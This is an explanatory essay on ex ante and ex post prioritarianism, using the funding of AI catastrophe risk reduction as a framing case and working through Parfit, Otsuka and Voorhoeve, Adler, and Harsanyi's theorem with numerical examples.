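# Ex ante and ex post prioritarianism applied to catastrophic AI risk

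## Priority to the worse off when outcomes are uncertain

Prioritarianism is the moral view that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Philosophers and economists use it to compare public policies, usually as an alternative to utilitarianism, under which equal benefits count equally whoever receives them. Prioritarianism is fairly easy to apply when a policy's effects are known, but harder when the policy only changes the probabilities of different outcomes.

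An AI catastrophe here means an event caused by AI systems that kills or permanently and severely harms a large share of living people. Suppose a government can either pay for a measure that lowers the chance of such an event from 2 percent to 1 percent or spend the money on people who are poor or sick today. Most of the people the measure protects can expect long and comfortable lives with or without it. Ex ante prioritarians count them as well off because their prospects are so good. Ex post prioritarians look at how each life goes in each possible outcome, so they give extra weight to the early deaths that the measure would prevent in the few outcomes where it makes a difference.

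### Lifetime well-being and the priority view

Either way, the calculation needs a number for how well a person's life goes. Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, a book on the ethics of regulating deadly risks, uses lifetime well-being, which covers the person's whole life rather than the current year. The analyst describes a life by attributes such as income and health in each year of it, then assigns that description a number. Using whole lives matters a great deal for catastrophes. A healthy 30-year-old with a good job is doing well today, but if she dies tomorrow, her lifetime well-being will usually be low because she lived only thirty years.

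Utilitarians add up people's well-being and prefer the larger total. Parfit (1997) set out the alternative, which he called the Priority View, in *Equality and Priority*: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." He started from Thomas Nagel's case of a family with two children, one healthy and one with a painful handicap. If the family moves to a city with special treatment, the healthy child ends up at 20 and the other at 10. If it moves to a suburb, they end up at 25 and 9. A utilitarian picks the suburb because its total is 34 rather than 30. Someone who gives priority to the worse off may pick the city, although the handicapped child gains only 1 there and the healthy child loses 5. They would still pick the suburb if the healthy child's gain there were large enough.

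Each of Parfit's units stands for an equal benefit, however well off the recipient, so it cannot stand for an amount of money. A hundred dollars usually does more good for a poor person than for a rich one, and utilitarians already favour the poor for that reason. Prioritarians count how much good the money does, then give extra weight to benefits to the worse off.

Prioritarianism is easy to confuse with egalitarianism, the belief that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. For a prioritarian, a benefit to a badly off person matters more because of that person's absolute level, whatever the level of anyone else. Parfit compared this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. If a disaster brings the better off down to everyone else's level and helps nobody, an egalitarian of this kind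 has to say that it was good in one respect, because it removed an inequality, while a prioritarian sees nothing good in it.

Prioritarians apply a priority function, g, to each person's lifetime well-being before adding up the results. The function always rises, so more well-being is better, but it gradually flattens, so a gain counts for less the better off a person already is. Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, offer the square root as an example. If two people have well-being of 100 and 36, the square roots are 10 and 6, which add up to 16. Moving ten units from the better off to the worse off leaves them at 90 and 46. A utilitarian is indifferent because the total is still 136, but the sum of the square roots rises to 16.27.

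Prioritarians must also choose how fast g flattens. In the widely used Atkinson family of functions, this is set by a priority parameter γ (gamma). A value of 0 gives a straight line and hence utilitarianism, 0.5 gives the square root, 1 gives the logarithm, and higher values give still more priority to the worse off. Prioritarians who choose different values can disagree about which outcome is better, as one of Parfit's cases shows. In one outcome, half the world's people are at 100 and half at 200, and the two halves do not know of each other. In the other, everyone is at 145. With the square root, raising a person from 100 to 145 adds 2.04 and lowering a person from 200 to 145 subtracts 2.10, so the unequal world is slightly better. With the logarithm, the gain is 0.37 and the loss is 0.32, so the equal world is better. Parfit warned that figures like these suggest more precision than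 there is.

### The two formulas

A policy with uncertain results gives each person several possible levels of lifetime well-being, each with a probability. Combining these into a single score requires applying g and taking an expected value, which is the average over outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Adler explains that the two versions of prioritarianism differ in which step comes first.

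An outcome x is one complete way things may turn out. Its probability under the policy is p(x), and person i's lifetime well-being in that outcome is wᵢ(x).

Ex ante prioritarians work out each person's expected well-being, apply g to it, and add across people:

Σᵢ g( Σₓ p(x) · wᵢ(x) )

Ex post prioritarians apply g to each person's well-being in every outcome, add across people, and take the expected value of the total:

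Σₓ p(x) · Σᵢ g( wᵢ(x) )

When the outcome is certain, each person's expected well-being is the level that person will have, and both formulas reduce to the sum of g(wᵢ). Two prioritarians who share the same g can therefore agree about every choice with known results and disagree only when there is risk. Utilitarians avoid this disagreement because their g is a straight line, so it makes no difference whether they apply g before or after taking the expectation.

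Two assumptions in the formulas matter for AI risk. The first is that the probabilities are the decision-maker's degrees of belief, so the formulas can be applied even though there is no series of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. The second is that the same people exist in every outcome, so the formulas cover what a catastrophe does to people already alive but not the later generations whom extinction would prevent from ever existing. Adler treats changing populations as a separate problem.

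Ex ante and ex post prioritarianism are both methods for evaluating a policy at the moment of choice, before anyone knows the result. The term "ex post" causes confusion because it sounds like judging the policy after the event, and Bovens (2014), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, calls it "somewhat ill chosen" for this reason. He explains the difference using a table with a row for each person and a column for each way things may go. An analyst using the ex ante method first values each row, which is one person's prospect, while an analyst using the ex post method starts with the columns of the same table, with the same probabilities. Adler and Sanchirico think "expected individual well-being" and "expected social welfare" would have been better names, but they keep the old ones because the literature uses them.

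### A gamble between 100 and 36

The smallest example has one person, with an even chance of a life at level 100 or level 36. If we assume, crudely, that every year of a good life adds one unit, she either lives to 100 or dies at 36. Her expected level is 68. Let g be the square root.

A person faces an equal chance of a life at well-being level 100 or 36, so her expected well-being is 68. An ex ante prioritarian who uses the square root to give priority to the worse off scores this gamble at the square root of 68, or 8.25. An ex post prioritarian takes the square roots of 100 and 36, which are 10 and 6, and averages them to get 8. A certain life at 66 involves no risk, so both methods score it at the square root of 66, or 8.12. The ex ante prioritarian therefore ranks the gamble above the certain life, while the ex post prioritarian ranks it below.

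| Option | Expected level | Ex ante score | Ex post score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of 100 or 36 | 68 | 8.25 | 8.00 |
| Certain 66 | 66 | 8.12 | 8.12 |

The ex ante prioritarian ranks the gamble above the certain 66, and the ex post prioritarian ranks it below. They would disagree in the same way about any certain level between 64, whose square root equals the gamble's average square root of 8, and 68, the gamble's expected well-being. Compared with the certain 66, the gamble offers an equal chance of gaining 34 units or losing 30. The ex post prioritarian values the gain at 1.88 and the loss at 2.12, because the loss falls lower on the scale, where each unit of well-being counts for more.

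The numbers measure well-being itself, and this literature normally takes expected well-being as the right measure of how good a gamble is for the person who faces it. The gamble is therefore better for the woman by two units, so the ex post verdict against it is not ordinary caution on her behalf. In *Prioritarianism for prospects*, Rabinowicz (2002) argued that priority weights belong to moral evaluation and not to a person's own prudence. On that reading, it would not be foolish for the woman to take the gamble, but an ex post prioritarian who chooses for her should still give her the 66. Many people find this hard to accept, and Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve built their well-known case against the priority view on it. Ex ante prioritarianism avoids this problem when only one person is involved, because g always rises and so the option with the higher expected well-being is always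 preferred, as it is under utilitarianism.

The ex post verdict also depends on where the scale's zero is set. If we add 100 units to every level, she has an even chance of 200 or 136 against a certain 166. The differences between the levels are unchanged, but the ex post scores are now 12.90 for the gamble and 12.88 for the certain life, which reverses the ranking. Adler and Sanchirico note in passing that a sum of square roots is sensitive to an added constant in this way. So anyone who uses such a function has to say what sort of life counts as zero, and for lives that a catastrophe might cut short, this choice affects the answer.

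With more people, the two versions can differ much more. Adler and Sanchirico imagine Janet and John, who start out equally well off, and two policies. One gives a gain of 900 units to either Janet or John, with an even chance for each. The other gives both of them 400 for certain. Suppose both start from zero and g is again the square root. The ex ante prioritarian applies g to each person's expected level, which is 450 under the risky policy, and so prefers that policy by 42.4 to 40. The ex post prioritarian applies g to the final levels, which are 900 and 0 whoever gains, and so prefers the certain policy by 40 to 30. Janet and John would each do better in expectation under the risky policy, so rejecting it violates ex ante Pareto, the principle that a policy is better if it improves everyone's prospect.

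The people in the opening example face the same kind of gamble as the woman, but at far better odds. If each has a 98 percent chance of 100 and a 2 percent chance of 36, their expected level is 98.7. An ex ante prioritarian treats them as people at 98.7, close to the top of the scale, and so gives a small improvement in their prospects low weight. An ex post prioritarian treats the same improvement as a small chance of lifting someone from 36 to 100, and gives it more weight because much of that gain occurs at lower levels, where well-being counts for more.

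### Where the distinction came from

The disagreement is older than the priority view. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism with an example that *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009) restates in numbers. A prize worth 4 units can go straight to Ann or to the winner of a coin toss between Ann and Bob. Either way one of them ends with 4 and the other with 0, so a utilitarian is indifferent, but Diamond thought the coin toss was better. With the square root, the ex ante score is 2 if Ann gets the prize directly and 2.83 with the coin toss. The ex post score is 2 in both cases.

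Rabinowicz raised the issue for the priority view in 2002 and concluded that prioritarians should give up ex ante Pareto, the principle that a prospect is better overall if it is better for everyone. Adler and Sanchirico took up the problem in legal scholarship in 2006 and favored the ex post version. Fleurbaey was satisfied with neither version and proposed expected-equivalent prioritarianism, which finds the level of well-being that, if everyone had it, would be just as good as a given outcome, and then averages these levels across outcomes. Adler still defends the ex post version, chiefly because the ex ante version violates dominance, the principle that a policy is better if each of its possible outcomes is better than each possible outcome of the alternative. He concedes that his low opinion of ex ante Pareto is probably a minority view among theorists.

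## Thought experiments about one person and several people

An ex post prioritarian will sometimes turn down a gamble on a person's behalf even though it is good for her and affects nobody else. Otsuka and Voorhoeve took this as a reason to reject the priority view in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (2009). They compared a medical decision about one patient with the same decision about a group, and argued that prioritarians cannot explain why the two decisions should differ.

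### One patient and two treatments

A young adult in perfect health learns that she will soon develop one of two impairments, with an equal chance of each. The slight one would make it hard for her to walk more than two kilometres. The very severe one would confine her to bed, except for part of the day when other people could help her into a chair and wheel her about. She can take only one of two treatments, and she must take it before anyone knows which impairment she will develop. The first works only against the very severe impairment and reduces it to a severe one, so that she could sit up but would still need help to move around. The second works only against the slight impairment and cures it.

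Otsuka and Voorhoeve cite surveys in which people who imagine themselves in this position are typically indifferent between the treatments. The surveys used standard gambles, in which people say how large a risk of a very bad result they would accept for a chance of good health. If we measure well-being by such choices, her indifference means that both treatments raise her expected well-being by the same amount.

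Now a stranger who wants to do the right thing has to choose for her, without knowing what she would prefer. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think he may reasonably be indifferent too, so long as he considers her apart from how well or badly off others are. Whichever treatment he picks, both the possible gain and the possible loss are hers.

To illustrate what each kind of prioritarian would do, suppose her well-being is 16 with the very severe impairment, 25 with the severe one, 91 with the slight one and 100 in full health. Let g be the square root function.

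| | Treat the very severe impairment | Treat the slight impairment |
|---|---|---|
| Her level if the very severe impairment was coming | 25 | 16 |
| Her level if the slight impairment was coming | 91 | 100 |
| Expected level | 58 | 58 |
| Ex ante score | 7.62 | 7.62 |
| Ex post score | 7.27 | 7.00 |

The ex ante prioritarian is indifferent between the two treatments, as the patient is. The ex post prioritarian wants to treat the very severe impairment, and would want to even if curing the slight one did the patient more good. Suppose the slight impairment would leave her at 82 instead of 91. Curing it would then be worth 18 units, twice as much as treating the very severe impairment. The ex post prioritarian would still treat the very severe impairment, leaving the patient's expected level 4.5 units lower than if the slight one were cured. Otsuka and Voorhoeve call it unreasonable to require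 a treatment with lower expected value for the only person concerned.

### The same decision for a group

Next, the stranger faces a large group. Half of them will develop the very severe impairment and half the slight one, and everyone must get the same treatment. Each person would be indifferent between the two treatments in his or her own case. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the stranger should no longer be indifferent and should treat the very severe impairment, because otherwise some people stay at 16 so that others can go from 91 to 100.

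Ex post prioritarians also favour treating the severe impairment in the group case, since they calculate the same sum as before with more people in it. The ex ante prioritarian's choice depends on whether anyone can know who will develop which impairment. If doctors can already tell, the people heading for a level of 16 have poor prospects, and both versions favour them. If every member of the group has an even chance of either impairment, everyone's expected level is 58 under both treatments, and the ex ante prioritarian is indifferent, although she is certain that half the group will end up near the bottom. If the cure for the slight impairment were a little more valuable, she would have to choose it.

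The single patient is a problem for the ex post version, and the group with equal prospects is a problem for the ex ante version. In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) distinguishes more cases, using two strangers, Tom and Ted. We could raise a badly off person from 10 to 20, or a well-off person from 80 to 91, which is a slightly larger benefit. We must decide in advance which kind of benefit to provide. The table gives the verdicts when g is the square root, and also those of the competing claims view, which gives the worse off extra weight only where different people's interests conflict.

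| What we know | Ex ante | Ex post | Competing claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom is at 10 and Ted is at 80 | 10 to 20 | 10 to 20 | 10 to 20 |
| One is at 10 and the other at 80, with even odds as to which | 80 to 91 | 10 to 20 | 10 to 20 |
| Both are at 10 or both are at 80, with even odds | 80 to 91 | 10 to 20 | 80 to 91 |
| Only Tom is affected, and he is at 10 or 80 with even odds | 80 to 91 | 10 to 20 | 80 to 91 |

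For the competing claims column, we consider only Tom and Ted. When they share the same fate, their interests never conflict, so the answer is the same as for Tom alone. A catastrophe that strikes everyone together has roughly this structure.

### Separate people and a single life

Rawls complained that utilitarians do not take seriously the distinction between persons, which philosophers call the separateness of persons. Someone may sensibly have a painful operation this year for better health later, because she will enjoy the benefit herself. Utilitarians reason about a whole population in the same way, as if a gain to one person made up for a loss to another.

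Otsuka and Voorhoeve also appeal to the unity of the individual. The patient's good and bad futures are both possible futures of hers, so her chance of the good one can help to justify exposing her to a risk of the bad one. They argue that prioritarians overlook this unity by treating her possible futures as if they belonged to different people, and that utilitarians wrongly treat a group as if it were one person.

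The competing claims view builds on both ideas. When we cannot help everybody, we compare people's claims to our help. A person's claim is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they are. Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why health related inequalities matter*, gives a case without risk. One treatment would bring Aisha to a moderately good life, at level 50. The other would do nothing for Aisha but would cure Ben completely, and would produce slightly more total well-being. Voorhoeve thinks we clearly could not justify curing Ben if the difference in total well-being is small enough, since this would leave Aisha much worse off than Ben for little overall gain. When there is only one patient, nobody else has a competing claim, so the stranger can do what is best for her in expectation.

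Nagel's family with two children, one of them disabled, lends itself to the same treatment. Agmon and Hitchens (2019), in *Prioritarianism*, put numbers on a version in which a stranger has to choose between the city and the country. In the city the disabled child would be at 40 and the other at 50. In the country they would be at 20 and 90. Then they imagine a single child with an even chance of turning out disabled, facing the same four levels. Her expected level is 45 in the city and 55 in the country. With the logarithm, an ex post prioritarian sends her to the city, just as he would send the two siblings there. (With the square root he would choose the country both times, so the example needs a fairly strong priority for the worse off.)

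Suppose the stranger chooses the country and the single child turns out to be disabled. He can justify the choice to her by saying that he was trying to give her the best expected life. He can't say this to the disabled sibling in the family of two, because the choice benefited only the other sibling, who was already better off. Otsuka and Voorhoeve conclude that there is more reason to choose the country for the single child than for the siblings, even if that extra reason is not decisive.

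### How firm is the judgement about one patient?

The objection starts from a judgement that many prioritarians do not share. Porter (2012), in *In Defence of the Priority View*, points out that Otsuka and Voorhoeve cite a survey to support their judgement about the group, but at that point cite none for their judgement about the stranger and the single patient. Porter finds it quite natural to save the patient from the chance of a life spent mostly in bed, even if she is indifferent or slightly prefers the other treatment. Helping her matters more if she gets the worse condition, because that condition is worse.

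Roger Crisp defended the priority view against the case in 2011. Otsuka and Voorhoeve answered in *Reply to Crisp* (2011) that one of Crisp's examples supports their critique. *The Priority View* (2018) defended the view against both of Otsuka and Voorhoeve's papers. The two sides mostly report different reactions to the single-patient case, though.

Porter also argues that Otsuka and Voorhoeve misdescribe their own objection. The separateness of persons must forbid only unjustified losses. If it meant that one person's gain could never justify another's loss, we could hardly distribute anything, since nearly every policy leaves someone worse off than an alternative would. Prioritarians do have an account of which losses are unjustified. A case with a single patient involves no separate people to respect, so the objection must be that prioritarians neglect the unity of the individual.

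That seems right, but renaming the complaint doesn't answer it. Porter answers it with an analogy to punishment. Emma has killed someone and, on some theory of just punishment, deserves ten years in prison. We could instead give her an even chance of fifteen years or immediate freedom. Emma both bears the risk and might benefit, but a retributivist would not think this is a reason to let her gamble. A prioritarian who thinks justice is about protecting people from bad lives can likewise deny that it is a reason to gamble in the patient's case.

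The analogy is weaker than Porter needs, because a treatment is chosen to benefit the patient, while punishment is not usually meant to benefit the person punished. Porter replies that punishment honours the criminal on Hegel's theory, but this will not help readers who do not already accept that theory. Porter also accepts that, on this defence, a stranger who simply maximises one patient's expected well-being commits an injustice.

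Parfit imagines doctors treating an unconscious man, Dick, whose wishes they cannot discover. Many people think we should take fewer risks on someone else's behalf than that person could rationally take for themselves, and Parfit uses this view to support treating the more severe condition. This view is plausible, but one can accept it without being a prioritarian. For example, a trustee may have to be careful with other people's money simply because it is theirs.

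### Whether Ted's presence matters to Tom

Parfit has a better argument, which does not depend on one's reaction to the patient. He compares the case involving only Tom with one where either Tom or Ted is badly off and we do not know which. In both cases, Tom has an even chance of being at 10 or 80, and our options would do exactly the same things for him. Parfit therefore finds it hard to defend Otsuka's view that we should provide the smaller benefit, to the badly off person, when Ted is involved but need not when Tom is alone.

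Suppose we provide the larger benefit and Tom turns out to be at 10. In a 2012 restatement that Parfit discusses, Otsuka says that Tom cannot object if he was the only person affected, because we can tell him that our choice gave him an equal chance of a bigger benefit. But we could tell him the same thing if Ted were also affected, so Parfit asks why this reply would answer Tom's complaint in the first case but not in the second.

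One reply is that the smaller benefit is certain to reach somebody badly off when Ted is present, but has only an even chance of doing so when Tom is the only person involved. Parfit does not think certainty can matter in this way, because if we should save ten lives rather than five, we should also prefer an even chance of saving ten to an even chance of saving five. But only the probability changes in that comparison, whereas adding Ted also makes Tom's bad luck coincide with somebody else's good luck. Defenders of competing claims think this coincidence makes the moral difference. Parfit shows that Tom's own prospects cannot explain why the cases differ, but he does not rule out that a conflict between Tom and Ted explains it.

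An ex ante prioritarian can accept Parfit's comparison and draw the opposite conclusion. If Tom alone should get the larger expected benefit, and Ted's arrival changes nothing for Tom, then the pair should get the larger expected benefit too. The argument challenges anyone who treats the two cases differently, but it doesn't show which of the two judgements to give up. Most people would probably have to decide by asking which judgement they are more confident about.

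Parfit gives a reason to keep the judgement about the pair. It sounds absurd that we ought to do something expectably worse for everyone, but he thinks this is because we confuse it with doing something actually worse for everyone. When we don't know which of Tom and Ted is badly off, the larger benefit is expectably better for both, but it is certain to be worse for the one who is badly off. This reply is strong in that case but much weaker when Tom is alone or when he and Ted share the same fate, because the larger benefit may then turn out to make nobody worse off.

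The kind of uncertainty may also matter. In *One by one*, a thesis defending the separateness of persons, Steuwer argues that we should discount people's claims only for objective risk. If Tom's condition is already settled but unknown to us, his claim would seem to keep its full strength. If his condition still depends on chance, his claim would shrink with the odds. The formulas for both versions of prioritarianism use the decision-maker's degrees of belief, so they treat the two situations alike.

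### Extra years for Jack or Jill

Otsuka and Voorhoeve have a second argument, for readers who do give some extra weight to the patient's bad outcome. They say that this weight, however large, should increase when the gain and the loss fall on different people. Parfit restates their example in years of life. Jack is 40 and ill. One treatment would let him live to 70. Another offers an even chance of living to 90 or to 60. If each extra year is an equal benefit, the second treatment is better for Jack in expectation. An ex post prioritarian only just agrees if we choose an Atkinson priority function with a parameter of 3, because the gain from 70 to 90 then counts for about 9 percent more than the loss from 70 to 60.

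Now Jack and Jill are both 40 and ill, and must have the same treatment. With the safe treatment, both live to 70. The risky one has two equally likely results: Jack lives to 60 and Jill to 70, or Jack lives to 70 and Jill to 90. The possible gain and loss are the same as before, but Jack now bears the risk of the loss and Jill has all the chance of the gain. The ex post score has not changed, so an ex post prioritarian must again choose the risky treatment. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think this would be wrong, because Jack's possible loss should weigh more when the compensating gain would go to somebody else.

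Parfit answers in two steps, first showing that the extra weight cannot belong to the goodness of outcomes. Suppose that Jack's living to 90 instead of 70 would improve the outcome slightly more than his living to 70 instead of 60, and that Jill's living to 90 instead of 70 would improve it slightly less. Then twenty more years for Jack would be worth more than the same twenty years for Jill, which cannot be right if they matter equally. I see no good way around this argument, so any shift must concern what we ought to do.

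Parfit then lets prospects count as well, suggesting that we have stronger reasons to benefit people the worse off they are or can expect to be. If Jack alone takes the gamble and Jill lives to 70 whatever we do, his life expectancy rises to 75. If instead Jack bears the risk and Jill gets the chance of gain, his life expectancy falls to 65 and hers rises to 80. The expected years total 145 in both cases, but in the second they are spread less evenly and Jack's prospects are poor. Parfit therefore has a reason to object to the risky treatment in the second case but not in the first.

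In effect, Parfit has added the ex ante formula to the ex post one. The ex ante formula alone reflects the difference. With a parameter of 3, the risky treatment improves the ex ante score by about 40 percent less when Jill has the chance of gain. But Parfit's explanation works only if the prospects are unequal. If we toss a coin to decide who bears the risk, both have a life expectancy of 72.5, and the complaint about Jack's poor prospects disappears, but one of them may still die at 60 while the other lives to 70. Judging by what Otsuka says about Tom and Ted, equal prospects would not satisfy him.

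### What the patient would have chosen

Prioritarians can also say that things other than well-being matter. If Dick wakes up and asks for the treatment with the higher expected benefit, Parfit thinks the doctors should normally respect his choice, even if the other treatment would make the outcome expectably better. Respect for such choices would explain why one-person cases are special, with no change to the priority function, because a patient can decide what risks to take with her own life but Jill cannot consent to Jack's losses.

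Otsuka and Voorhoeve try to block this reply by supposing that we know nothing reliable about the person's preferences. In the family example, the child is too young to have formed any. Agmon and Hitchens argue that this supposition undermines the example. If we know nothing about what a child wants or enjoys, we cannot say that life in the country would put her at 90, since she might hate the outdoors. We could say so only on an objective-list theory of well-being, on which certain things, such as education, make a life better whatever the person thinks of them. If we know enough about her to assign the numbers on some other theory, we also know enough to ask what she would choose, and we can appeal to autonomy again.

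In correspondence with Agmon and Hitchens, Otsuka raised the intermediate possibility that we know the child's character and general appetite for risk but not what she would choose between these gambles. They reply that this is enough to work out what she would choose on reflection, and that deferring to that choice is a way of respecting her autonomy. They admit that their argument does not answer the objection for prioritarians who hold an objective-list theory, but they think some of these prioritarians can also escape it if attitudes to risk are separate from well-being and people can rationally differ in those attitudes.

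The others avoid the objection by agreeing that the stranger should give at least some weight to the patient's expected well-being, but then the ex post formula alone no longer determines what he should do. Otsuka went further in *Prioritarianism and the measure of utility* (2015), which, on Agmon and Hitchens's reading, held that the stranger may reason purely prudentially on the child's behalf, with no extra weight for the bad outcome. *Hypothetical choice egalitarianism and the separateness of persons* offers a related reply, based on what people would choose if they had the chance. It is meant to help luck egalitarians, who object to inequalities that people did not choose, as well as prioritarians, because Voorhoeve and Marc Fleurbaey had accused both of ignoring the boundaries between people.

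### Claims without comparisons

Even if Otsuka and Voorhoeve are right about the patient and the group, it does not follow that inequality matters in itself. *The Priority View Bites the Dust?* (Williams 2012) distinguishes a telic priority view, about the goodness of outcomes, from a deontic one, about how we ought to treat people. Williams argues that a difference between conflicts within one life and conflicts between lives does not defeat every pure version of the priority view.

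Restricted prioritarianism is one such position. Its supporters give priority to the worse off only when people have competing claims, and they measure each claim by the size of the benefit and the person's absolute level. They can be indifferent between treatments for the single patient and still choose to treat the very severe impairment in the group. Defenders of the comparative competing claims view add that a person's claim is stronger when she is worse off than others whose interests conflict with hers. Both positions give the same answers about the patient and the group, so these cases give no reason to prefer one over the other.

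Parfit defends the absolute measure and reads Otsuka and Voorhoeve as comparing each person with other actual people generally. This matters in practice because, if Tom turns out to be at 10 while everybody else is at 50, helping him reduces inequality even though nobody else's interests are at stake. Otsuka told Parfit that once we take other people into account, he might agree with a prioritarian about what to do and object only to the explanation. The case of the lone patient therefore has less bearing on real policies than it first appears to, since real patients live among other people.

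Voorhoeve defends ignoring them by comparing this to how Galileo set aside air resistance to see what gravity alone would do. Parfit takes the test further. He imagines one hell in which fifteen people each suffer a hundred years of agony, and another in which a billion people each suffer for one minute. The total suffering is slightly greater in the second, but Parfit thinks the first is clearly worse. Inequality cannot be the reason, since everyone in each hell suffers equally, but prioritarians can point to how badly off the fifteen are. Parfit ends the article by saying that his prioritarian principles do not apply when different people would exist in different outcomes. The two hells seem to be such a case, since their populations are so different, but he does not discuss this weakness in the example.

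### When only one of two people will exist

Recent work discusses a case of Otsuka's with two possible people, only one of whom will ever exist. Suppose Ann would have the very severe impairment and Bob the slight one. Each has an even chance of existing, and we must choose a treatment before we know who will exist. We cannot tell Ann that we were giving her a chance of Bob's better life, because she could never have been Bob. There is also no second actual person who is better off than she is. It still seems better to treat the very severe impairment. Ex post prioritarians can explain this easily, but egalitarians seem unable to.

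Otsuka no longer relies only on what we can justify to each person. In *How it makes a moral difference that one is worse off than* (2018), he argues that it matters whether someone is worse off than she could have been, but that how good a distribution is also matters, regardless of who occupies which position. In *Equality for Prospective People*, Voorhoeve (2021) extends egalitarianism to people who might exist by comparing how good each person's prospects would be if that person came into existence. Ann's prospects would be much worse than Bob's, so an egalitarian can object to the inequality. In *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could*, O'Brien (2026) also disputes the advantage that Otsuka's case appears to give prioritarians.

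## Formal arguments for and against each version

People react differently to the cases of the patient and the group, so much of the debate is instead about general principles for ranking uncertain policies. The two most important are dominance and ex ante Pareto. Under dominance, a policy is better than an alternative if its worst possible outcome is better than the alternative's best. Under ex ante Pareto, a policy is better if it gives everyone higher expected wellbeing. A related principle, ex ante Pareto indifference, holds that two policies are equally good if everyone's expected wellbeing is the same under both. No prioritarian can accept both dominance and ex ante Pareto, even though these principles seem harmless.

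### A gamble for two people

Adler proves this with two people, Lillian and Maya. One policy has two equally likely outcomes: Lillian is at 70 and Maya at 30, or Lillian is at 30 and Maya at 70. The other policy gives each of them slightly less than 50 for certain. Let the certain level be 49 and g be the square root.

| | First outcome | Second outcome | Expected level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble: Lillian | 70 | 30 | 50 |
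| Gamble: Maya | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| Certain policy: each of them | 49 | 49 | 49 |

In either outcome of the gamble, one person gets 70 and the other gets 30, and the square roots of these levels add up to 13.84. Under the certain policy, both get 49, and the square roots add up to 14. Both outcomes of the gamble are therefore worse than the certain outcome, so the certain policy is better by dominance. But Lillian and Maya each expect 50 from the gamble and only 49 from the certain policy, so the gamble is better by ex ante Pareto.

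The proof works for every priority function g. Because g flattens, 50 for each person is always better than 70 for one and 30 for the other, and it stays better if we lower both 50s by a small enough amount. The limit is about 47.9 for the square root and 45.8 for the logarithm. If g is nearly straight, the gap below 50 is tiny, but it always exists. Any level in that gap produces the contradiction. Ex ante prioritarians choose the gamble and violate dominance, while ex post prioritarians choose the certain policy and violate ex ante Pareto.

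Utilitarians avoid the conflict because they rank the outcomes differently. For them, both outcomes of the gamble are worth 100 and the certain outcome is worth 98, so the two principles agree. Adler gives another example of how dominance depends on the ranking of outcomes. One policy is certain to leave one person at 25 and another at 81, although we don't know who will end up at which level. The alternative leaves both at 50. Dominance requires a utilitarian to choose the first policy, because its total is 106 rather than 100. It requires a prioritarian who adds up the square roots of well-being to choose the second, because its total is 14.14 rather than 14.

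### What Harsanyi's theorem adds

The example of Lillian and Maya shows that prioritarians can't hold both principles. A theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955 goes further and rules out almost every view except utilitarianism. Alexandrie (2023) traces the whole conflict to Harsanyi's theorem in *Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?*.

Harsanyi assumed that each person's ranking of policies and society's ranking both conform to expected utility theory, on which we assign a number to each outcome and rank gambles by the probability-weighted average of these numbers. He also assumed ex ante Pareto indifference. Together, these assumptions imply that society's number for an outcome is a weighted sum of the individuals' numbers. If we also treat people alike, the weights are equal, and if the individuals' numbers measure their well-being, the result is utilitarianism.

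A simpler argument shows why these assumptions imply that only total wellbeing can matter. Suppose three people have wellbeing levels of 70, 50 and 30. A lottery would assign them these levels in one of three equally likely arrangements, giving each person a one in three chance of each level. Everyone's expected level is 50, so by ex ante Pareto indifference the lottery is exactly as good as everyone having 50 for certain. But the three arrangements differ only in who has which level. If we are impartial, they are equally good, and a lottery among equally good outcomes should be as good as any one of them. So 70, 50 and 30 is exactly as good as 50, 50 and 50. The same argument works for any levels and any number of people.

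Utilitarians take this as strong support, because they can keep every assumption. Adler answers that they must then be indifferent between those two distributions, which prioritarians reject. The problem also extends beyond prioritarians. Anyone who thinks that moving a fixed amount of well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one improves the outcome, so long as it doesn't just swap their positions, lacks a rule that satisfies both principles. Adler and Sanchirico had already shown that the ex post version of every view that cares about equity conflicts with ex ante Pareto in some cases. Egalitarians therefore have to choose between the principles too, and anyone who is more sure that distribution matters than that ex ante Pareto is true can reject Harsanyi's conclusion and, with it, ex ante Pareto.

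### Adler's case for the ex post version

Adler keeps dominance and gives up ex ante Pareto. He thinks expected utility theory is correct, and only the ex post formula fits it, but he puts little weight on this by itself because many people reject the theory. Dominance is much harder to reject. If we knew what two policies would lead to, anyone who judges policies by their results would choose the one with the better result. Adler finds it arbitrary to accept this but refuse to apply it when we don't know the exact results, yet know that any result of one policy would be better than any result of the other.

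Diamond's coin toss shows how far the ex ante formula can depart from dominance. Suppose Ann can still have the prize of 4 outright, but the prize for the toss between her and Bob shrinks to 3. With the square root, the toss scores 2.45 and giving Ann the full prize scores 2. The ex ante prioritarian therefore chooses an outcome with one person at 3 and the other at 0 over an outcome with one at 4 and the other at 0. She would choose the toss for any prize above 2.

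A defender of the ex ante view might reply that Bob deserves a chance, and that results are not all that matters. Prioritarians can accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* treats the view as a ranking of outcomes, which people can combine with other moral constraints on what we may do. But if the toss is better because it is fairer to Bob, we could count unfair treatment as a bad feature of the outcome in which Ann gets the prize without a toss, and so explain the toss without the ex ante formula. Fairness also seems too weak a reason to give up nearly half of the prize.

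Adler also appeals to a maxim about advice, taken from work by Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve. Imagine an adviser who ranks outcomes as you do but also knows what each policy would lead to. If you know what this adviser would recommend, you should do it. Suppose Felicia must choose between 49 each for Lillian and Maya and a gamble that would put one of them at 70 and the other at 30. She ranks outcomes by the sum of the square roots of their well-being. Felicia doesn't know who would end up at 70, but she knows the adviser would recommend 49 each in either case. If she chooses the gamble, she acts against what she knows a better-informed adviser would recommend.

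The maxim allows caution. A doctor may have three drugs, one that is sure to bring partial relief, one that would cure the patient completely, and one that would kill him. The adviser would recommend the cure, but the doctor doesn't know which drug that is, so she has no recommendation to follow and can sensibly give the drug that brings partial relief.

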